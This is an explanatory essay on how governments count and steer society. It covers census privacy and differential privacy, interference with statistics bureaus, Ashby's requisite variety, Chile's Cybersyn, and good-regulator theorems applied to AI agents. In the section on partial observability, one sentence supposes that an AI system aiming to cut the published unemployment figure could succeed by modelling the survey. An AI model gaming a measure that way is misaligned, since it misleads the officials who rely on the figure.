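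Congress removed even that protection in March 1942 with the Second War Powers Act, which let other departments obtain individual census records. Seltzer and Anderson reported in 2007 that the Bureau used this power in 1943 to give the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The tables affected far more people than the list. Keeping names secret gives little protection to a group whose members live close together, and a legislature can remove the secrecy rule after people have answered.

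The wartime exception to census confidentiality lapsed in 1947. US law now forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person and forbids other agencies from using someone's census answers against them. An employee who discloses answers can go to prison for up to five years, and individual records stay closed to the public for 72 years.

### Adding errors on purpose

Census tables can reveal information about individuals even when they contain no names. If one table shows only one woman over 80 on a block and another gives the race of everyone over 80 there, a reader may be able to infer her race. Researchers at the Census Bureau tested this on a large scale by searching for a set of individual records that would fit all the tables they used from the 2010 census. They got the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity exactly right for 46% of the population. By matching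 these records to commercial data, they could correctly name about 17% of the population. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected that many of the matches could be due to chance, since a well-populated block probably has somebody of almost any common age and sex.

For 2020 the Bureau adopted differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith had defined in 2006. The idea is to add random noise to the figures so that no published result depends much on any one person. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of records that differ by one person. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

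Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A small ε means strong privacy and a lot of noise. An agency can protect a headcount by adding a random number, positive or negative, with an average size of 1/ε. With ε at 0.5, the count is off by 2 on average, and including or omitting any one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of 1.65. An error of 2 is trivial for a town of 20,000 but serious for a block of ten people.

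Each new table weakens the privacy protection, so the Bureau had to divide a total ε among them. For the 2020 population figures used to draw voting districts, it chose a total of 17.14, under a variant of the definition that tolerates a tiny chance of exceeding the limit. Taken literally, that total allows a factor of about 28 million, which is almost no guarantee, although any single table uses only a small part of the total ε. The Bureau added no noise to the total population of each state.

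The random errors mainly affect people who need figures for small places and small groups. These errors largely cancel out when many blocks are added together, although the Bureau's later step of removing negative counts tends to push small numbers up. The undercount of Hispanic people does not cancel out when blocks are combined, and nobody knows its size on any particular block.

### Who controls the statisticians

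A ruler who dislikes a figure can punish the people who produce it. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and lowered its earlier figures for May and June. President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He said the numbers were rigged but gave no evidence. Such revisions are routine, because many employers respond late to the bureau's survey.

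A year later, Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that there was still no evidence of manipulation under McEntarfer or since. The bureau had continued to report job losses in some months. On 7 August 2026, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal, a few hours before the Senate confirmed the career economist Brett Matsumoto as commissioner.

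Cuts have done more visible damage. In 2025 the bureau collected fewer consumer prices and dropped about 350 producer price indexes. By one estimate, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. A 43-day government shutdown also left the United States without an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in the bureau's history. *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data*, published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities in November 2026, argues that staff cuts across the statistical agencies could hide the effects of reductions in food aid and health coverage. The think tank opposes those reductions.

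Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, tried to estimate the economic cost of the dismissal. They compared a newspaper-based index of economic uncertainty in the weeks before and after it. Uncertainty rose sharply, and from earlier research on such rises they inferred a loss of output of roughly $20 billion, compared with the bureau's annual budget of $704 million. The estimate is rough because the weak jobs report came out on the day of the dismissal, and a comparison of two weeks can't easily separate their effects. Erica Groshen is a former commissioner of the bureau.

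British statistics deteriorated without any such attack from a head of government. A committee of MPs described a toxic culture among senior ONS staff while the labour survey was becoming unreliable, in UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026). It criticised the supervising board and the Cabinet Office for not taking appropriate action. The chair of the board and the National Statistician both stepped down during the inquiry, and the UK Statistics Authority accepted the committee's findings in November 2026. A replacement labour survey has been delayed from November 2026 to 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from James Benford, Director General for Surveys and Economic Statistics Group* (2026), a summary of ONS correspondence with the committee. The ONS is also cutting back on health and local statistics to focus on the economy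 and population.

The new National Statistician, André Loranger, comes from Statistics Canada, which has not had the same trouble with its census. Statistics Canada (2026) reported a response rate of 98.4%, the same as in 2016 and slightly above the 98% in 2021. A record 91.2% answered without help from census staff. But only 62% of Canadians think the agency's data is reliable, according to Global News' *25% of Canadians say StatCan not free of political influence*.

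Response is high largely because the law requires Canadians to answer the census. In 2010 the government decided to make the long form voluntary, and the chief statistician, Munir Sheikh, resigned. Response to the long form dropped from about 94% in 2006 to 69% in 2011, then rose to 98% in 2016 after a new government made it compulsory again. Even a high response rate doesn't guarantee a complete count, because the rate leaves out people whose homes are missing from the address list.

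### Registers and AI as substitutes for asking

Denmark conducted its 1981 census without sending anyone a form, by linking registers of people, homes and jobs through each resident's personal number. This is cheap and avoids refusals, but it requires people to report when they move or leave the country. The UK is partly adopting this approach. It moved its migration statistics to administrative data in November 2025, and its 2031 census will use such data too, as Beyond the Vote (2026) notes in a summary of an ONS letter. Linking databases for statistics also makes it easier for governments to look up individuals, so the legal separation between the two uses matters more.

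Registers record people's dealings with an office, so the figures can change when the office changes its rules. Britain counts people who claim unemployment-related benefits and also measures unemployment by survey. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the number of claimants rose by about 120,000 in summer 2024 after the government changed an earnings threshold. A minister who watched only the register could have mistaken the effect of the new rule for job losses. Some unemployed people never claim, and some claimants have jobs, so the ONS still needs a survey to find out who is looking for work.

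So far the ONS uses AI mostly to process survey answers. One tool assigns occupation codes in two surveys and another, still on trial, helps to choose follow-up questions, according to Beyond the Vote (2025). An agency could go further and use a model to predict what people who refuse to take part would have said. This would be a more elaborate form of imputation with the same weakness, because the model would learn from people who answered, just as machine-learning estimates of poverty from satellite images depend on household surveys for training. If refusers started losing their jobs at a different rate from everyone else, the model's predictions would go wrong and the survey would not show it. Payroll records could expose part of that error within weeks, but they would not show whether the people who had left the payroll wanted another job.

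## Administrative categories and the variety they remove

When a statistical office gives every welder in the country the same occupation code, anyone who works from its tables has to treat all welders alike. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early contributor to cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations), found a way to calculate how much control decision-makers lose when they lack distinctions like those between welders. He measured complexity by variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can take. He used the term regulator for anything that acts to keep outcomes within a desired range, and his law of requisite variety gives the smallest number of different outcomes a regulator can achieve.

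### Ashby's table game

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, derived the law from a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). Both can see a table of letters. D picks a row, then R, knowing the row, picks a column. R wins if the letter in that row and column is an *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

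R can always win by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. But if R had to play the same column every time, D's three moves would produce three different letters.

The law applies to any table with this property: under any fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes. In other words, no letter appears twice in the same column. A table with *c* columns then contains each letter at most *c* times, so R can use that letter to deal with at most *c* rows. If the table has *r* rows, R needs at least *r* ÷ *c* different letters to cover them all:

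number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. In base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the variety of a single yes-or-no question.

### Twelve households and three payments

Suppose a welfare office can make three different payments, and there are twelve kinds of household, with weekly shortfalls of £10, £20, £30 and so on up to £120. Paying everyone the same would leave the twelve kinds in twelve different positions, so Ashby's condition holds, and under his law at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes must remain. The office can reach four by paying nothing to the four kinds with the smallest shortfalls, £40 to the next four and £80 to the last four. Every household is then short by £10, £20, £30 or £40.

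Now suppose the application form shows only whether a household is short by more than £60. Officials can't deliberately pay different amounts to households that look identical on the form, so they can choose between at most two payments, and at least 12 ÷ 2 = 6 outcomes remain. If they pay nothing to the lower group and £60 to the upper one, households are still short by £10 to £60. The rules may allow a third payment, but officials can't tell who should get it.

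A bigger budget doesn't reduce the variety of outcomes. If the office raises the payments to £60 and £120, no household is short any more, but one that lacked £10 now gets £50 too much, and there are still six outcomes. Extra money raises every household's position by the same amount, whereas a better question on the form could bring the positions closer together. But an office with only three payments gains nothing from knowing which of the twelve kinds a household belongs to if it already knows the right band of four.

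Ashby described the same limit by saying that a regulator can regulate no more than its capacity as a communication channel allows. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can bring him 576,000 bits of intelligence a day, but he would need ten million. Even if he knew everything, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders.

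### When a category does no harm

A category is a many-to-one map. It gives several situations the same label, so nobody can work back from the label to the situation. This does not impair control if one response suits every situation under the label. In another of Ashby's exercises, a butler is expecting one guest but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. If the butler learns only that the guest is a man, he can pour sherry, which both men drink, but if he learns only that a guest has arrived, no drink in the cellar suits all three.

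The same test applies to benefit rules. Suppose a school wants no pupil to go without lunch, and offers a free meal to everyone enrolled. The category "enrolled pupil" groups rich children with poor ones, and children whose parents lost their jobs last week with those whose parents didn't. Apart from pupils with special diets, they all need the same thing from the school at lunchtime. The rule costs more than feeding only the poor, but the school can apply it without knowing which pupils are poor.

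Suppose a council tries to prevent evictions by paying £100 a week towards rent to tenants who earned less than £15,000 last year. One tenant earned £30,000 and still has the job. Another earned the same but was laid off in January. The rule puts both in the category "above £15,000", although the first needs no help and the second may lose their home. Whatever the council pays people in that category, the amount will be wrong for at least one of these two.

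Some differences between outcomes may also not matter. If the twelve households have small savings, being £20 short may be no worse than being £10 short. Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes is *r* ÷ (*c* × *k*). If the households' outcomes can be grouped into equivalent pairs, *k* is 2, and three payments can reduce the number of outcomes to two.

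In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopaedia entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn call this kind of absorption buffering. They point out that a popular version of the law, that a regulator always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, is false in general because it ignores buffering. A bacterium, for example, copes with a complicated environment just by increasing or decreasing its random movement.

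### A tautology that can rule out a design

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that Ashby's law is a "limited tautology" and not a generally applicable law. He argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore many phenomena that contradict it and may overlook other ways to design a controller. He accepted it as one strategy among others, useful in certain situations.

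Ashby had already conceded that the law "owes nothing to experiment", since it concerns only which arrangements of a table are possible, and that it is trite in simple cases. But a tautology can still show that a design is impossible. Nobody needs a pilot scheme to find out that a form with one yes-or-no question cannot match support to twelve different needs. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a notebook page on his work, calls the law a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences".

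Dewhurst's warning about overlooked options still holds. Whether Ashby's condition holds in a particular case is an empirical question. A government may also do better to change the table. If it requires employers to give three months' notice of redundancy, fewer tenants will suddenly be unable to pay their rent, and the council's crude category will do less damage. Ashby's law doesn't specify how to choose the right responses. Ashby later worked on a related question, whether a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates.

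### Attenuators and amplifiers in government

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, applied Ashby's law to organisations. He argued that because citizens far outnumber officials, a government must either reduce the variety that reaches it or increase the variety of its own responses. A variety attenuator is anything that reduces the number of distinctions reaching a decision-maker, such as a category, an average or a yearly report. An amplifier lets a few decisions produce many different responses. A benefit formula that takes account of rent and number of children is an amplifier because parliament passes it once and it generates thousands of different payments, though it still needs accurate figures for both.

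Every government has to attenuate, or reduce the variety it deals with. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi treat bureaucratic categories as abstractions that discard detail so that large societies can coordinate. Beer complained that governments seldom design their attenuators. He thought the usual ones suited a slow-moving society and that governments had kept them after society sped up.

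Government departments are attenuators because each deals with only part of a person's situation. Suppose a family has a damp flat, a child with asthma and rent arrears. The housing department records a repair, the health service an illness and the benefits office a debt. None records that the damp may be making the child ill, or that the parent fell behind with the rent after missing work to look after the child. Aggregates are attenuators too. In the earlier example, the district's total wealth hid the split between herds and buildings.

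Reporting delays can make a government's response worse than doing nothing. Suppose an economy swings from boom to slump and back every two years, and figures take a year to reach the finance ministry. The ministry learns of the slump when the next boom is at its peak, so it stimulates an economy that is already overheating.

Beer also thought that organisations tended to use computers to reduce variety where they should have increased it, and vice versa. A computer that prints a long monthly report on every factory, for instance, gives a minister more detail than anyone can read. In 1971 the Chilean government gave Beer the chance to design a better system.

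### What Cybersyn filtered, and how far it got

By the end of that year Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over all of Chile's major mining firms and 68 other companies. The historian Eden Medina describes the resulting difficulties in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006). The government appointed temporary managers and divided the posts equally among the coalition parties. Some were unqualified or corrupt, and workers sometimes refused to obey a manager from a rival party. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at Corfo, the state development agency, had read Beer's books and asked for his help. Allende insisted that the system decentralise control and give workers a part in running it.

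The team called the system Cybersyn. Engineers visited factories, talked to workers and managers, and chose about five important indicators for each plant, setting a normal range for each one. Plants were to send in their figures by telex, a network of typewriter-like machines that exchanged text. In Santiago, a program called Cyberstride would discard figures within the normal range and use statistical forecasting to distinguish brief deviations from the start of a trend.

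An alert would first go only to the plant's manager. If the manager didn't solve the problem within a set time, the alert would go to the committee for that industry, and then to Corfo. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom", because they determined how long a plant could deal with its own problems without interference.

Cyberstride filtered out routine variation but kept the exceptions. If one of a hundred equal plants stops work, average output falls by only 1%, which a minister could easily miss, but Cyberstride would report the stoppage. However, engineers chose its indicators in advance, so it could miss any trouble that didn't affect those indicators.

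According to Medina, the telex network was the only one of the system's four parts that the government used regularly. Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972, but a simulator of the Chilean economy remained experimental. The team built a prototype operations room, with seven chairs facing screens of data, but it never went into service. Beer had promised real-time control, but plants sent data once a day, and the team had to keep reminding managers to send it. The plan was to include 26.7% of the nationalised industries by May 1973.

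Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent its results straight to Corfo without notifying the plant managers. The centre was therefore getting its information without the procedure meant to protect the plants' independence. Beer warned that an old system of government could turn his tools into instruments of oppression if it adopted only some of them.

In October 1972, truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. Medina describes in *Project Cybersyn* how officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where to send fuel and raw materials. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. One energy official said it made it possible to coordinate the 200 trucks still loyal to the government while 40,000 drivers were on strike. Factory indicators would not have shown that a road was blocked, but the telex machines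 carried ordinary text, so people could report things that no engineer had thought to list.

After the strike, Corfo used the network to compile a daily report on production and transport from data a few days old. Chile's earlier economic statistics had taken six months.

Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure how much Cybersyn helped during the strike, which cut industrial output by about 9%. He used a model to predict the damage to each of twenty sectors. The four sectors the government prioritized did better than predicted, by 17 index points on average. This is fairly weak evidence, because four sectors picked at random would show as large an advantage over the rest about one time in ten. The benefit was also concentrated where the state owned the firms, supply chains were simple and the army helped with distribution, any of which could have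 protected output without Cybersyn. Food and drink needed coordination most, but prioritizing it made no measurable difference.

Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project "a masterful branding effort". That is a fair description of the operations room, which became the symbol of Cybersyn without being used, but it understates how useful the telex network was. Flores came to think that even a finished Cybersyn could not deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices or a lack of foreign credit. During a second truck strike, in August 1973, the network helped officials locate trucks but could not stop opponents from attacking them. The military coup in September ended the project.

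### Letting people near the case decide

A government can restore some of the missing variety by giving caseworkers discretion. A caseworker who visits a household can notice things the form omits. If she could identify all twelve kinds of household in the earlier example and choose any payment, she could reduce the number of outcomes from six to one.

This works only if her decisions depend on the household. Ashby proved a version of his law that makes the point exactly, using entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain something is:

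*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − [*H*(*R*) − *H*<sub>*D*</sub>(*R*)]

Here *H*(*E*) is the uncertainty of the outcomes, *H*(*D*) of the cases and *H*(*R*) of the responses. *H*<sub>*D*</sub>(*R*) is the uncertainty that remains about the response when the case is known, which measures how much treatment varies between identical cases. If the twelve kinds of household are equally common, *H*(*D*) is about 3.58 bits. Officials who match three equally common payments to the right households have an *H*(*R*) of 1.58 bits and no variation between identical cases. They can reduce the uncertainty of the outcomes to 2 bits, equivalent to four equally common outcomes. If they drew the same three payments by lot, both terms in the brackets would be 1.58 and cancel out, so the office would have no more control than if it paid everyone the same.

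American asylum decisions suggest how much outcomes can vary between similar cases. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombian applicants at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

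Discretion also takes time. A caseworker with 200 households and a 40-hour week has at most 12 minutes a week for each. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that front-line staff cope with such pressure by inventing their own routines and sorting people into rough types. These informal categories can be cruder than the official ones, and a claimant can't appeal against a category that nobody has written down. Head office loses information too, because it can't tell good judgement from favouritism if a caseworker records every unusual payment as "exceptional circumstances".

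In 1996 the US Congress devolved cash aid for poor families to the states, replacing the federal system with fixed grants and giving states wide freedom over who qualified and how to spend the money. For every 100 poor families with children, 68 received cash aid in 1996 and 21 in 2020, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The same law introduced time limits and work requirements, so devolution was not the only cause of the decline. But states used their freedom to move money to other purposes as well as to adapt aid to local needs.

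Local decision-makers also can't see how their choices affect people elsewhere. A factory manager in Chile who dealt with a shortage by hoarding steel might have stopped production at another plant that needed it more. Beer accepted that one division must sometimes give way to the needs of others, and thought only the top of the organisation could settle such conflicts. To settle a conflict over steel, managers at the top still need to know how much each plant has.

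## Whether steering requires a model of what is steered

Ashby's law of requisite variety puts a lower limit on how many different outcomes a regulator has to accept. It leaves open whether a regulator needs a model of the system to choose its responses well. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to have proved that it does. If they were right, nobody could steer an economy or an epidemic well unless a model of it existed somewhere in the government. Their theorem is sound but much weaker than the paper's title suggests, and later researchers have worked out conditions under which a claim closer to the title is true.

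### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a system that can be in any of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator sees the state and picks a response, possibly at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. If *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*, the entropy is

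*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) measures a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the same outcome always occurs. The paper proves that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way.

Suppose a government grain office wants to keep the price of bread predictable. The harvest is poor, average or good equally often, and the office has four possible responses.

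| Harvest | Sell from store | Do nothing | Buy for store | Buy for export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | steady price | high | high | high |
| Average | low | steady | high | high |
| Good | low | low | steady | steady |

After an average harvest the office does nothing, and after a good one it buys for its store. After a poor harvest it tosses a coin between selling and doing nothing. The price is then steady in five years out of six on average and high in the other, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. (Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an abstract example with the same probabilities.) High prices are already rarer than steady ones, so selling more often after poor harvests moves the two probabilities further apart, which always lowers the entropy. If the office sells after every poor harvest, the price never changes and the entropy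 is zero.

The same argument works for any table. If a regulator mixes two responses to the same state that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall, so an optimal regulator never does this. It may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome. After a good harvest, for example, the office might toss a coin to decide whether to buy for store or for export. Conant and Ashby regarded this as unnecessary complexity. Once the office always makes the same choice, it has a single response to each harvest, which completes the proof.

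### Why a mapping may not be a model

Conant and Ashby called the mapping a model because the regulator's actions are then "the system's actions as seen through a mapping". A model of the grain market in the ordinary sense would let somebody predict the price. The office's rule is to sell after a poor harvest, do nothing after an average one, and buy after a good one. A clerk could follow it without knowing why it works. Whoever wrote the rule either knew something like the table or found the rule by trial and error, but the proof takes the table as given.

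The mapping can even be constant. The school that gives every enrolled pupil a free lunch is an optimal regulator. By Conant and Ashby's definition, its lunch rule is therefore a model of its pupils, even though the rule contains no information about them. Harwood thinks it isn't sensible to call such a regulator a model.

The word "every" in the title is also wrong, since Conant and Ashby themselves exempted optimal regulators that are unnecessarily complex. Their test of success also does not measure whether an outcome is good. A thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F (177°C), an example Harwood borrows, would score very well on it.

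The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which is a more serious problem for governments. Officials build land registers and censuses because they can't see society perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) judges the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

### When a regulator has to keep a model

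John Wentworth, a researcher in the theory of agents, wrote that the 1970 paper may have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen in mathematics. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he first allowed for imperfect information and replaced low entropy with high expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had used its data to work out the probability of each state and had thrown the data away. It need not actually do this. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) contains a proof of a version for entropy, which Wentworth had left open.)

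He then looked for conditions that would force a regulator to keep such probabilities. Suppose a ministry surveys three districts in autumn and finds that the chance of famine is 20% in one, 45% in another and 70% in the third. In spring it must decide where to send grain. If it is certain to send grain wherever famine is more likely than not, it can record a yes or no for each district and discard the survey. But the threshold for sending grain may depend on the cost of transport, which nobody will know until spring. The ministry would need to distinguish 45% from 20% if transport is cheap and the threshold is 30%, and 45% from 70% if transport is expensive and the threshold is 60%. Because either could happen, it has to keep all three figures distinct.

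Wentworth proved that a regulator must contain a model of the system it steers if four conditions hold. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, receive some of its information before it knows which decision it will face, and store as little as it can. The possible decisions must also be varied enough that any two different assessments of the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. The stored information is then equivalent to the probability of each state of the system, given the data.

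This helps explain why a register designed for one decision, such as a land tax, serves later ones badly. But few governments are short of storage. A ministry that keeps the whole survey can calculate probabilities later, so Wentworth's result doesn't require it to build a model in the meantime.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life have built many devices that do their job with no apparent model inside. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) found a sense in which even these devices have one, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They count a device as a good regulator if it and its surroundings, taken together, never leave some set of acceptable conditions once they are in it. An observer can then list, for each internal state of the device, the surroundings that may accompany it within the set.

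A thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees, with the heater on only when the room is between 19 and 22. An observer can interpret "heater on" as a belief that the temperature is between 19 and 22. Virgo and colleagues proved that beliefs attributed this way always change consistently with what the device does and senses, and that according to these beliefs its goal is always satisfied.

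Virgo and colleagues' theorem has no exceptions, but the beliefs it attributes to a regulator may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change as each suspect is eliminated. Virgo and colleagues stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer should always start by building one. An economist could attribute beliefs about the labour market to any benefit rule that works, even if nobody in the ministry was following the labour market.

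### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. It concerns an agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action from its goal and what has happened so far. The paper assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions to choose from and never chooses at random. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

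Under these assumptions, somebody who knows only the policy can calculate an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

An examiner can get the estimate by making the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose an AI system runs employment policy, and a training course gets each participant into work with a probability of 30%, a figure the examiner doesn't know. He asks the system to put 100 people through the course and to commit, with its first action, to either at most *k* or more than *k* of them finding work. A competent system will choose "more than 10" when *k* is 10 and "at most 50" when *k* is 50. It will switch when *k* is about 30, so the examiner learns the probability even if the figure appears nowhere in the system's code.

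If an agent can handle goals made up of 101 sub-goals and is always at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the formula limits the error to about 7 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.7 points would take goals about a hundred times as long. The guarantee is weak for rare events, such as bank runs. If an event has a probability of 0.1%, the estimate could be wrong by nearly 0.5 percentage points, almost five times the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard with a very poor idea of how likely the event is.

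Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no model if it only pursues goals one step ahead. Even if it pursues all such goals optimally, nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from its choices.

They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption of competence. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that such uneven competence is to be expected, by proving that if an agent is less than optimal and looks only at its goal and the current state, no limit on its failure rate can hold for goals of every length. They therefore certify an agent's model one transition at a time. Their algorithm compares the agent's choices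 with the transition's true probability, which the examiner must measure independently.

An agent with a single goal can manage with far less knowledge of its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, asked how much somebody who knew nothing about an environment would learn from seeing the best policy for one reward. The answer in bits is exactly the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. Such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each. A system that only shortens hospital queues could do so perfectly and still encode very little about the town.

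No society fits these assumptions closely. A shipyard that closes may never reopen, so a society may be unable to return to some earlier states. People also change their behaviour when policy changes, so the probabilities don't stay fixed. Conant and Ashby allowed for slow drift by letting the regulator's mapping change over time, but the recovery theorems make no such allowance.

### When part of the system is hidden

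Governments also see only part of the society they govern. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that have incomplete information and may choose at random, as long as their chance of success is always more than half the best possible. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The test goals have no time limit, so such an agent can achieve them by acting at random for long enough. It needs knowledge only for its first action, when it must commit to the likelier of two goals.

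The result holds only if the examiner defines these goals in terms of the hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that always receives the same observation can satisfy them without knowing anything about the world. By analogy, a system whose goal is to reduce unemployment has to encode something about jobs, but one whose goal is to reduce the published unemployment figure might do well by modelling the survey.

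Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asked what an agent has to remember, assuming only that it performs well on average. Suppose two tenants each earned £30,000 last year, but one has since been laid off. The laid-off tenant has a 90% chance of falling behind with the rent, and the other has a 10% chance. A system that remembers only last year's income has to make the same prediction for both, so it will be right half the time on average. One that also remembers the layoff will be right 90% of the time. A system that does well on such cases must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two tenants.

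Nayebi points out that tasks can't force an agent to keep distinctions they don't test, so a good record on rent arrears is no evidence of knowledge about health. A yes-or-no prediction shows only whether the system acts as if the probability were above or below a half. To recover the probability itself, an examiner has to repeat the question with many different thresholds.

### Correcting errors and anticipating causes

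Conant and Ashby distinguished two kinds of regulation. An error-controlled regulator acts once the outcome has started to go wrong, and a cause-controlled regulator acts on whatever is about to disturb the outcome. In their example, when a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But in a stream of icy air, nerves in the skin detect the cold first, and the blood warms up without cooling at all. Conant and Ashby called error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because the regulator can't respond until some error has occurred.

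Correcting errors as they appear is inferior to anticipating their causes if the aim is to have no errors at all, but it requires much less knowledge. A thermostat needs only a thermometer and a switch to deal with frost, an open window or a room full of guests. A heater that worked purely by anticipating causes would have to measure all of these and predict how much each would change the temperature.

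Unemployment benefit is error-controlled, meaning that the government pays people after they lose their jobs and claim, so no official has to forecast which firms will fail. If a family loses £400 a week and payments start after five weeks, the error is £2,000 of lost income. To prevent it, officials would have to pay people before they lost their jobs. Suppose 200 of 10,000 workers will be laid off next month, and a forecast correctly flags 160 of them but also wrongly flags 490 (5%) of the others. Three-quarters of the advance payments would go to people who keep their jobs, and 40 of those laid off would still have to claim and wait. Unless the forecast is much better than this, the government would probably do more good by paying claims faster.

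Error control works poorly when the damage is hard to undo or the correction comes too late. A government can't wait for people to drown before deciding how high to build a flood wall. The finance ministry whose figures arrived a year late was using error control on a system that changed too fast for it. Chile's Cyberstride program combined error control, based on reports of deviations, with forecasts.

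Even error control depends on some knowledge of cause and effect. A thermostat wired backwards will heat a room that is already hot. Benefit officials can be confident that money raises a family's income, but an education ministry that changes the curriculum in response to poor exam results may not know whether the change will help. Officials need a fuller model when a policy involves many dependent steps, as when a city has to buy land, lay drains and build houses before anyone can move in. They need it most when they must handle many such projects with different aims.

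### Where the model sits when an AI system steers

Suppose a government hands its employment policy to an AI system that performs well on many long and varied tasks. If the assumptions of Richens and colleagues roughly hold, the system's choices contain information about how the labour market responds to policy. None of the theorems requires the officials to have that information, and they can set goals and read results without it, much as the clerk in the grain office could apply a rule without understanding prices.

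The theorems don't locate the information inside the system either. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, points out that in an earlier theorem on causal models by Richens and Tom Everitt, the agent's competent responses imply the model, but the agent need not represent it internally. Li and colleagues prefer a definition based on internals, under which a network has a world model if a simple function can translate its internal activity into some condition of the world that people can understand. By this standard, a program that looks up every position in noughts and crosses in a complete table has no model of the game, however accurate it is.

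Officials could apply a test based on choices even to a system whose supplier keeps the internals secret. If they have some access to the internals, other methods may be possible. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes a way to recover how an environment works from the values that certain agents learn to assign to their actions, though it doesn't cover environments that the agent sees only in part.

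Nayebi notes that the number of questions needed to recover a whole model from choices grows with the length of the goals, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and goals of length 100, it is roughly 200,000. Ten yes-or-no facts about a society already give 1,024 possible states, which raises the number to more than 500 million.

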